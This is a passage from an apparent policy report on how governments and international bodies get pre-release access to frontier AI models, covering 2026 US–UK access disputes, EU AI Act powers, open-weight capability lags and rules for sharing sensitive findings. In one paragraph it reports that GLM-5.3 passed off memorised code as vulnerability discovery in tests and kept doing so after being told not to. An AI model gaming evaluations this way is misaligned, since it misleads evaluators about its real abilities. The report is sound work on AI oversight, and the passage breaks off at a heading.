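The directive's wording was alarming for foreign evaluators because, read literally, it covered any foreign tester at UK AISI as well as ordinary customers. The institute had already done its main tests. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. But evaluators often need to test a model again after an update, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview. A directive like this one could leave an institute with an outdated result and no way to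 check it.

The next intervention did not use export law. On 25 June CNN reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), so fear after the Anthropic case does not fully explain why OpenAI agreed.

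### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners, all of them American organisations, and did not give it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received this one. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials feared this was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

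The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An institute can follow the frontier without testing every model, but Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, the two fields in which a missed danger could matter most.

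De Zoete did not say why Anthropic had withheld it. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to do so but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story. Semafor's report of 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI. On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. The company was evidently willing to let some outsiders look closely at its work while it left out the British government's testers.

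On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Neither company would discuss the request with reporters, and the White House did not respond to questions about it.

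The official's account does not explain why UK AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. If the policy covered every new frontier model, either the US had finished reviewing Astra before the British test or officials applied the policy unevenly. In the first case, the policy would only require that the US review models first, which is less serious than a ban but can have the same effect when the American review lasts until launch. It is also unclear whether the request explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but neither the company nor any named official has confirmed that the request was the reason.

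### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed course after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In a speech the next day, Narayan said that the government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the speech at length.

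Narayan used the word "retain" rather than "regain". The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Bloomberg described the outcome as the reversal of a US policy, but Narayan described no such policy in his quoted remarks. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access to that model was valuable because Google had limited it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. But the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, and Narayan's remarks did not establish whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

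Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing 40 days before access returned. The gap in British access to that model was longer than the American review window and may not have ended.

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| June directive | Anthropic's statement gives its scope and timing | A US official confirmed who sent it |
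| Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete's letter says no organisation outside the US had it | Suspicions of an American request |
| September request | No named official | Politico's US sources; a British official speaking to Bloomberg |
| October access | Narayan confirmed testing of new models, naming Gemini 4 Argon | Reports that the White House had reversed a ban |

### The home government's veto

Both a developer and its home government can refuse a foreign evaluator access to a model. The June directive shows that the US can do this by law. The request to OpenAI the same month suggests that the US may not need a legal order, since the company agreed without one. A government with this much influence over a company can decide which foreign testers see a model, even when the company wants their help.

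The British case also shows that a home government may change its mind. Britain had the best-funded testing institute, a close alliance with the US, and a minister with access to the key decision-makers. Even so, Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling a reporter, "You have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." A government without Britain's unusual advantages would have had less to bargain with, and an international body would have to bargain on behalf of members that Washington regards as rivals.

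British institutions had expected some of this. The Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to new models, according to Minval Politika's summary of a Financial Times report. A House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. Two researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access between governments. Such guarantees make more sense than another agreement with a company, because only the US government can promise not to block a test. But an informal guarantee would last only as long as the US government wanted it to, and a treaty could take years to negotiate.

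Britain could also pass a law making testing a condition of selling a frontier model there, but it had not done so by October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the measures Narayan announced contained no new regulatory powers and no obligations on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

### Compulsory access in the EU

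The EU already has such a law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can demand access through an API (the interface that other software uses to reach a model) or deeper technical access, including to the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal.

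These powers have an advantage over a memorandum because the developer cannot decline. They apply only to companies that place their models on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold of training computation, so officials may learn that a model exists before its release. They still would not know whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

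Because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the model was probably outside the Commission's reach. In September the company gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only the older Mythos 5, The Next Web reports. By keeping a model inside its borders, a home government can put it beyond the EU's powers without challenging them. If an American order forbade what the Commission demanded, the simplest way for a company to obey both would be to keep the model out of Europe.

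The EU's leverage comes from the size of its market. A developer that hopes to sell there later has a reason to cooperate early, since the Commission will be able to examine the model anyway. The EU has less leverage over a model built for a few American infrastructure companies and government agencies, because its developer has little to lose in Europe. After the June directive, the Commission could only protest. It argued that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika.

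### Japan, Australia, Singapore and others

Other governments have looser arrangements. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 and another with the Australian government in 2026. Such agreements make it easier to work together on evaluation, but the developer still decides what to share, and the American veto applies to them as it does to Britain's. In September 2026 Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more "domestic and international partners", so Japan and Australia would also have needed the US government's cooperation to get the model.

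Several of these governments now want firmer rules. Biometric Update reports that on 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, signed by 22 leaders, including those of Australia, Singapore, Canada and Germany. They asked developers for mandatory testing before deployment by independent evaluators with enough access to do it properly. The leaders of the US and China did not sign.

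### Chinese developers

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given a foreign government's evaluators a model before release. The Chinese models that American and British testers have examined were already public. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These asked companies to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by "home governments" and other bodies those governments approved. The commitments gave foreign governments no right to test models, and they already gave the home government a say in who could.

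China also reviews AI services at home. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. This process mainly covers content and does not provide for sharing results abroad. A Chinese company that wanted to show an unreleased model to UK AISI would have to consider the Chinese government's reaction, much as Anthropic has to consider the US government's. No such case is known, so it is impossible to say whether a Chinese company has ever asked.

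### Multilateral bodies

No developer, American or Chinese, is publicly known to have given a multilateral body pre-deployment access to a frontier model, whether a UN body, the OECD or the Network as a group. The closest precedent is two joint tests in late 2024, in which the British and American institutes examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both institutes had their own relationships with the companies, and the two governments trusted each other. ENISA, which serves 27 countries, received a model that customers were already using.

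Part of the explanation is that nobody could have accepted such an offer, since neither the UN Panel nor the Network has a laboratory. A willing developer would have to decide who should receive the model, whose computers it would run on and who would pay if it leaked. Building a laboratory could settle those questions, but the developer's home government could still veto access. An American company would have to consider whether the US government would let it show UN testers a model that had recently been withheld from British testers.

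An international body could avoid this problem by working with findings instead of models. A national institute with access would run the test and report the result, and the body would decide whether to rely on it. For this to work, governments would have to accept others' evaluations, and Biometric Update notes that the proposals for a UN convention on AI safeguards don't settle whether governments would do so.

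## What any forum can learn from open-weight models

An international body can test a model without the consent of the developer or its home government if the developer has already published the weights. When the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) put the weights of its GLM-5.2 model online in June 2026, it gave up any say over which foreign testers could examine it. A body that tests only open-weight models will see new capabilities late, however, because the best of these models can do roughly what the best closed models could do some months earlier.

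### What a download provides

Any tester can download an open-weight model and have the deepest level of access to it for as long as they like. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, notes that some of the institute's own safety research requires access to weights. Testers also save on security because they do not have to protect weights that are already public.

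Published weights also make it much easier to check somebody else's result. A developer can change or withdraw a model it hosts but cannot alter copies others have downloaded, so a second laboratory can repeat a test on the same model a year later and publish the results. Licences vary. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists some other open models as "restricted use". A UN body would have to read the licence but could skip negotiating for access.

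By the end of October, several outsiders had tested GLM-5.3, the successor that Zhipu released in August, including Anthropic, a competitor. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of vulnerabilities from the Chrome browser. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview managed 56, a difference well within chance. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open ones, but anyone who doubts its figure for GLM-5.3 can download the model and try to reproduce it. Nobody outside could do the same with Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about it. Outsiders also still need Anthropic's cooperation to check the Mythos Preview figure.

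### What the tester still has to bring

Running the model can be inexpensive. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimates that one 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. UK AISI used other hosting companies for the open models and warns that real costs may differ, but an international organisation could easily afford several times that amount. The main expenses are the range itself and the specialists who build it and read the transcripts.

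Training a model further or studying its internals costs more, because the tester needs control of the hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Just holding it in memory at one byte per parameter would take ten Nvidia Rubin chips with 288 gigabytes each. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions with suitable chips in only 30 countries. A UN body could rent chips in any of them, but many of its members could not do this work at home.

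Skill in testing models is harder to obtain. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The memorised code sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes only supported what the model had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly prohibited it. A tester who counted only correct answers could have mistaken memorisation for skill at finding new flaws. Cutting off internet access would not have helped, because the code was already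 in the model's weights.

Inexperienced testers can also understate the danger. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did. Much of what GLM-5.3 could do in August was therefore within reach of the base model Zhipu already had in June. Other groups with enough money and skill can also keep training a released model, so a reassuring test result may become outdated even if the developer does nothing.

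The UN Panel's second thematic brief, published in November 2026, addressed capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel said that countries can use existing AI systems, adapt open-weight models or build their own, and that modest-cost language models built from open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data work well. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the UN Innovation Network's website, adds that besides access, countries need expertise and the capacity to evaluate systems. This includes test sets written with native speakers, because safeguards are easier to get around in some languages with little training data.

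This is good advice for a health ministry choosing a model. Following it would also give a country people who know how to run one. That matters because the Panel found in July that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models (reported in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). But adapting a small model for farmers is very different work from drawing out a large model's ability to attack a network. The Panel's suggestion that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" in this way also applies mainly to risks from the systems they use themselves. Someone with a frontier model can still attack the power grid of a country that never buys one. The Panel did ask for effective guardrails on frontier models, before and during deployment.

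### How far open models trail

UK AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber attack by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as each open one. It gave the models 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025.

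The headline estimate understates DeepSeek's lag. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

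Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or eight points on the index. This method is lenient to open models because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resamples. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier.

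Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and leading closed developers do not always release their best models. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months, so its estimate of the general lag has grown slightly, while UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has shrunk.

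A newer cyber estimate is closer to the top of UK AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October 2026. The estimate is based on Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing.

| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
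| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

When the frontier moves quickly, a model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched the general score of a closed model only 3.4 months older. But that score was 51, and the best closed model had already reached 60.

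### How late a forum would learn

Suppose open models trail closed ones by L months, and a group of institutes takes T months to test a new open model together and agree on the result. A forum that can test only open models learns of a capability L + T months after it first appears in a released closed model. GLM-5.2 came out in June and UK AISI published its results in July, so T can be about one month for an experienced institute working alone. Several institutes that first have to agree on a method might need three months. With L between four and seven months, the total delay is five to ten months.

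In the power-grid case, if a closed model released in January could get from a company's office network into its industrial controls, an open model would gain the same ability sometime between May and August. The forum would have its result between June and November, whereas an institute with pre-deployment access might have known the previous December. By the time the forum knew, it would be too late to ask for stronger safeguards before the closed model's release, and the 30-day American review would be long over.

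But for some purposes the forum is less late than this suggests. From January until the open release, an attacker has to go through the closed model's developer, which can monitor use and ban accounts. After the open release, nobody can do that, so the danger is hardest to control from then on. The forum is only T months behind that point. It can shorten T by writing its tasks in advance, but it has no control over L.

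UK AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. A forum could help defenders use this time without testing any models itself. When an institute publishes a worrying result for a closed model, the forum can add the usual lag and tell members roughly when to expect an open equivalent. If a forum had done this after Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, it would have forecast an open equivalent between August and November. Anthropic's ExploitBench figures suggest that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in August, but on Epoch's broader index it only matched the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The early end of the forecast would therefore have been right for the skill ExploitBench measures and too early for others. UK AISI also warns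 that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of April. Such forecasts also need somebody to publish findings on closed models, which the American centre has reportedly stopped doing.

A late finding is most useful where the remedy is slow or has not yet begun. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The obvious response is to shorten that interval, which is worth doing however old the capability is. A grid operator replacing equipment over several years also loses little if the warning arrives six months late. Many countries will encounter AI mostly through cheap models that local firms download and adapt. Gill, the UN envoy, made this point to Goldberg before the Barbados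 summit, saying that AI risks "do not arise only at the frontier".

### Released weights cannot be recalled

A test of an open-weight model almost always comes too late to inform the most important decision, whether to release the weights. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the model, restore safeguards that users have removed, or see who is running it. If the test then shows that the model gives real help to attackers, the forum can only warn people and press for defences.

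The report *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) concludes that developers should open a model in stages, and only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks, rather than defaulting to openness or secrecy. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries more about how restrictions would affect poorer countries. He argues that open weights are one of their few routes to AI capacity, and that restricting them without a supervised alternative would push users towards unmonitored channels. He also points out that researchers have removed safeguards from closed models that customers can fine-tune.

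Gomes is probably right about models that are already public, but his case is weaker for future models. Much of his evidence of displacement concerns existing computer chips, which smugglers can move across borders. If a company keeps a model's weights to itself, there is nothing to smuggle unless someone steals them. A closed developer that discovers a customer removing safeguards can at least cut that customer off.

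Defenders benefit from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Critics reply that criminal groups can change their methods in a week, faster than hospitals can. That is a good reason to test models before release instead of afterwards.

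A forum confined to open models could still influence the next release. Its finding on GLM-5.2 would come too late for that model but might affect what Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, if the forum reported within the two months between the releases. Developers could also wait longer between launching a model and releasing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July but scheduled the release of its weights for the end of the month. In a gap like this, outsiders can test the model as ordinary customers while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. A forum could reasonably ask for longer than two weeks.

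### Who gains from open release

Privileged access becomes less valuable as the lag between closed and open models shortens. The lag measured by UK AISI fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, which cut the institute's head start over a forum limited to open models by two or three months and gave defenders that much less time to prepare. A universal body therefore becomes better informed relative to the club members, but all of them have less time to act. Early access remains useful however short the lag becomes, because only tests done before release can inform the decision to release a model.

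The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Western governments can examine some of China's best AI without asking for access. In July 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was well behind the best closed American models. It published this despite the reported June order to stop such publications. The Decoder reported that British and American testers later examined Kimi K3 together and found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

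Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the best American models. They can download American open-weight models, but the strongest in Epoch's data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored about 11 points below Kimi K2.6. Governments that read only the public reports will therefore learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones, regardless of which are more dangerous. China can fairly complain about this unequal scrutiny. A universal body can also do useful work on open models, since any member can check that work. The United Nations already says the UN Panel makes its assessments available to all member states simultaneously.

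This depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights, and one of them has partly stopped. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own interface, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026. Epoch's data also list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as closed, so the practice is not entirely new. Moonshot has not followed, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models. These examples do not show a general Chinese turn towards closed release, but a company that catches up with its American rivals may see less reason to publish its best model's weights.

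Chinese developers may also fall further behind. Tom's Hardware describes tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, along with stronger defences against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. If testing then takes one to three months, a forum limited to open models would learn of a new capability ten months to a year after its first release. Defenders would have longer to prepare, but the forum would depend even more on governments with access to closed models to learn what defenders should prepare for.

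## Which findings are sensitive and how they pass between governments

A forum that cannot test closed models has to rely on a government that can. That government can share more or less depending on what its finding contains. UK AISI could safely tell every country that a model had broken into a simulated control room, but sharing the transcript would show attackers how to do the same.

### What could do harm if it leaked

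Some evaluation findings reveal the developer's trade secrets, such as the model's architecture, its training data, or the existence of a new product. A leak mainly hurts the company, which can agree to disclosure if it sees an advantage. But *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that pre-release results could alert competitors to a coming product, and that they might then rush out their own and spend less time on safety.

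Information hazards are facts that make harm easier to cause once they spread. In an evaluation record, these are mostly working attack methods and the elicitation methods that brought out a dangerous ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* also includes the test questions among them, because someone could use them as training data. Publishing any of this is unsafe even with the developer's permission, since the harm would fall on other people.

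A third group consists of security-sensitive facts about particular targets. The model may have found an unpatched flaw in a control system, or the test may have shown that a country's grid operators would not notice an intrusion. The affected manufacturer or government needs to know at once, but others should not be told until it has fixed the problem.

The remaining findings are conclusions about what the model can do, how often and under what conditions, and what defenders should do about it. Institutes can usually state these safely, but Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that a leaked result can guide malicious groups towards approaches they would not have thought promising.

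Findings also need to stay secret for different lengths of time. An unreleased product stops being a secret on launch day. A software flaw loses its value to attackers as users install the fix, although that can take years on industrial equipment. A dangerous method in biology may stay dangerous permanently, because weaknesses in the human body can't be fixed the way software flaws can. If an institute set one release date for a whole record, it would publish some of it too early and the rest too late.

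### One finding at four levels of detail

Suppose an institute tests an unreleased model on a simulated electricity company, and in four of ten attempts the model gets from an office computer to the systems that control the substations. The institute could report this result at four levels of detail.

| Level | What it contains | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Public sentence | "In a test before release, an AI model reached the control systems of a simulated electricity company without human help." | Anyone |
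| Warning | Adds the success rate, the fact that nobody was defending the network, the general type of network layout that let the model through, and what operators should check first | Governments and grid operators |
| Technical summary | Adds the model version, token budget, tools, state of the safeguards, affected products, and the stage at which each failed attempt stopped | Security-cleared evaluators in other governments |
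| Full record | Adds transcripts, attack code, prompts, the exact flaws, and whatever the developer disclosed about the model | The institute and the developer; each manufacturer gets the part about its own product |

The public sentence omits the developer's name because naming the developer would reveal an unreleased product. It also contains nothing a grid operator could act on. The warning provides most of the practical value, because an operator can separate two networks without knowing exactly how the model crossed between them.

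Anyone who receives only the warning has to trust the institute's judgment. A specialist with the technical summary could judge whether the simulated network was realistic and whether the testers had given the model enough tokens, and would also know that ten attempts are weak evidence. A second laboratory would need the full record and access to the model to repeat the test.

Warning a government therefore takes much less detail than convincing it. An ally that already trusts the institute could act on the second level. A rival might suspect that the warning was a trick to make it spend money or delay its own products, so it would want the full record, which a rival is the least likely to get.

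Removing detail can also make a finding sound worse. The public sentence does not mention that six attempts failed or that the network had no defenders. The institute should add both facts, because they would not help an attacker, and journalists and ministers will mostly read the public version.

A biology finding would be harder to divide into a warning and a technical summary. The institute could warn that a model helped beginners with laboratory work more than an internet search did. But if the technical summary named the procedure, or the step at which beginners had needed help, a malicious reader would learn what to ask the model about. The institute might have to leave out the details that another government's biologists would need to check its conclusion.

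### Thurnherr's framework for the Network

The idea of sharing dangerous AI findings with a limited group is older than the institutes. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that trusted parties could share information on hazardous capabilities among themselves, and publish it if they found that wider release would do no harm. This sharing would resemble what companies already do with information about cyber attacks. The report left open how to decide which parties to trust.

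Lara Thurnherr of King's College London proposes rules for what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. Under these rules, the institutes would share information by default if it contains no proprietary or otherwise sensitive research and could not advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks if it leaked. If it clearly fails either condition, they would keep it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases individually.

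| Tier | What Thurnherr places there |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation and risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| "Gray Area" | Evaluation results once the model is out, detailed evaluation methods, preliminary research, risk estimates and capability forecasts |
| "High Trust" | Pre-deployment results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other proprietary information, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

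The Network's public output so far fits the first tier. It consists mostly of guidance on methods, alongside software such as UK AISI's Inspect.

The framework is less convincing on pre-deployment results, which move from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" when the model launches. Thurnherr puts them in "High Trust" before then because a leak could help competing companies or rival states, and the developer might stop cooperating with the institute. But the launch reveals only the commercial secret. Attack methods become more useful to criminals once they can get the model. A warning is most useful before the launch, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguards and grid operators have time to prepare.

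The framework puts detailed evaluation methods in the middle tier, although Thurnherr acknowledges that a leak could help malicious actors elicit the same dangerous abilities. In the power-grid case, the institutes could therefore consider sharing an elicitation method while withholding a one-line conclusion. This is mainly because the categories are too broad, with "results" covering everything from the public sentence to the full record. Thurnherr recommends splitting them further. Sorting findings by level of detail would let an institute send the warning before release and withhold the method afterwards.

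The framework also assumes that developers give access voluntarily, so an institute that shares too much may lose that access. This is still true of UK AISI but much less true of the EU AI Office, which can now compel developers to provide information. Thurnherr expected that such powers would reduce the value of good relations with companies and that the framework would need to change. The framework does not cover a threat from a government, such as the reported White House threat to British access in 2026. If UK AISI wanted to tell Japan about a flaw in an American model, it would now have to consider the US government's reaction as well as the company's.

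The framework also barely addresses recipients that have AI companies of their own. It treats the British and American institutes as the holders of privileged information, and the other members as partners who can offer agreement, trust and extra research capacity in return. But France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, and either company would benefit from early news of an American competitor's weaknesses, which makes a leak more tempting. On the other hand, a country with its own developers also has findings to trade, and it would stop receiving other countries' findings if it leaked. This applies most strongly to China, which the framework would exclude from almost everything as a geopolitical competitor.

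Thurnherr lists consensus, trust and capacity as the benefits of sharing, and mentions helping another country defend itself only in passing, in connection with the misuse of a stolen model. But a government whose power grid is at risk would want the finding mainly to defend itself.

### Who has to agree before a finding moves on

An institute may not be free to share its findings, even when sharing is a good idea. If UK AISI had tested an American company's unreleased model and wanted to send the technical summary to Japan, it would first have to check its agreement with the developer. A typical confidentiality clause limits the use of the company's information to an agreed purpose, lists who may see it, and requires the company's consent to show it to anyone else. Institutes and developers mostly do not publish the detailed terms of their testing agreements.

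An institute can report its own conclusions if a confidentiality clause covers only what the company supplied, but if the clause also covers what the testers found, the developer can veto a warning about its own product. Agreements between institutes do not remove this difficulty. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), some institutes aim to share information collected from AI companies, and even access to models, but companies may not want sensitive model data to circulate freely across several jurisdictions.

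Evaluators who work for a government also have legal duties to protect confidential information. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets they learn in their work unless the law authorises it. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 can apply to damaging disclosures of information that another state supplied in confidence. British freedom of information law exempts material that a company provided in confidence, so members of the public cannot easily obtain it.

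**Originator control** is a further restriction, under which a government may pass on information it receives only with the consent of whoever supplied it. If the threat model for the grid test drew on American intelligence, UK AISI would need American consent before sending Tokyo any part of the finding that revealed that intelligence. It might also need the developer's consent, and the model could launch before the answers arrived.

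Originator control also makes some sharing possible, because an intelligence agency is more willing to help a foreign partner if it knows the partner will not pass the material to a third country. The rule works well for a first transfer, such as between two allies planning a test together, but badly when information has to be passed on several times, such as a warning that 50 governments need within days.

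The most developed route for secret findings is classified exchange between close allies. Under a typical security agreement, each side protects the other's secrets to a comparable standard and lets only cleared staff see them. The members of the "Five Eyes" alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have exchanged intelligence this way for decades. The NSA leads the American process for deciding which AI models need review, so it could pass a finding to its British counterpart, GCHQ, without involving the Network. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes.

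This route can carry a full record, but the people who receive it may be unable to use it. A cleared official in London cannot simply forward a classified report to the engineer who runs a substation. Intelligence agencies therefore write a "tearline", a version of the report without sources and methods that the recipient can distribute more widely. The warning in the four-level example would serve the same purpose. An institute that writes it alongside the full record can save days of negotiation over what to cut.

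The EU has the clearest published rules. Article 78 of the AI Act applies to the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including any outside experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. All of them must keep the information they obtain confidential and protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it.

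Under Article 78, these duties do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. The article also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, provided the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Neither UK AISI nor the UN Panel is a regulator, so this permission probably does not cover them. The Commission could still send them conclusions that contain nothing confidential.

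Nuclear and chemical inspectors have common rules for storing and marking secrets, but the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes sets none. The phrase "as appropriate" in the statement does not release members from promises to developers or from secrecy laws. The Network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, marked its published guide "OFFICIAL", the lowest of three British classifications. Members that want to exchange anything more sensitive have to use their bilateral agreements, if they have them.

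### The US–China incident channel

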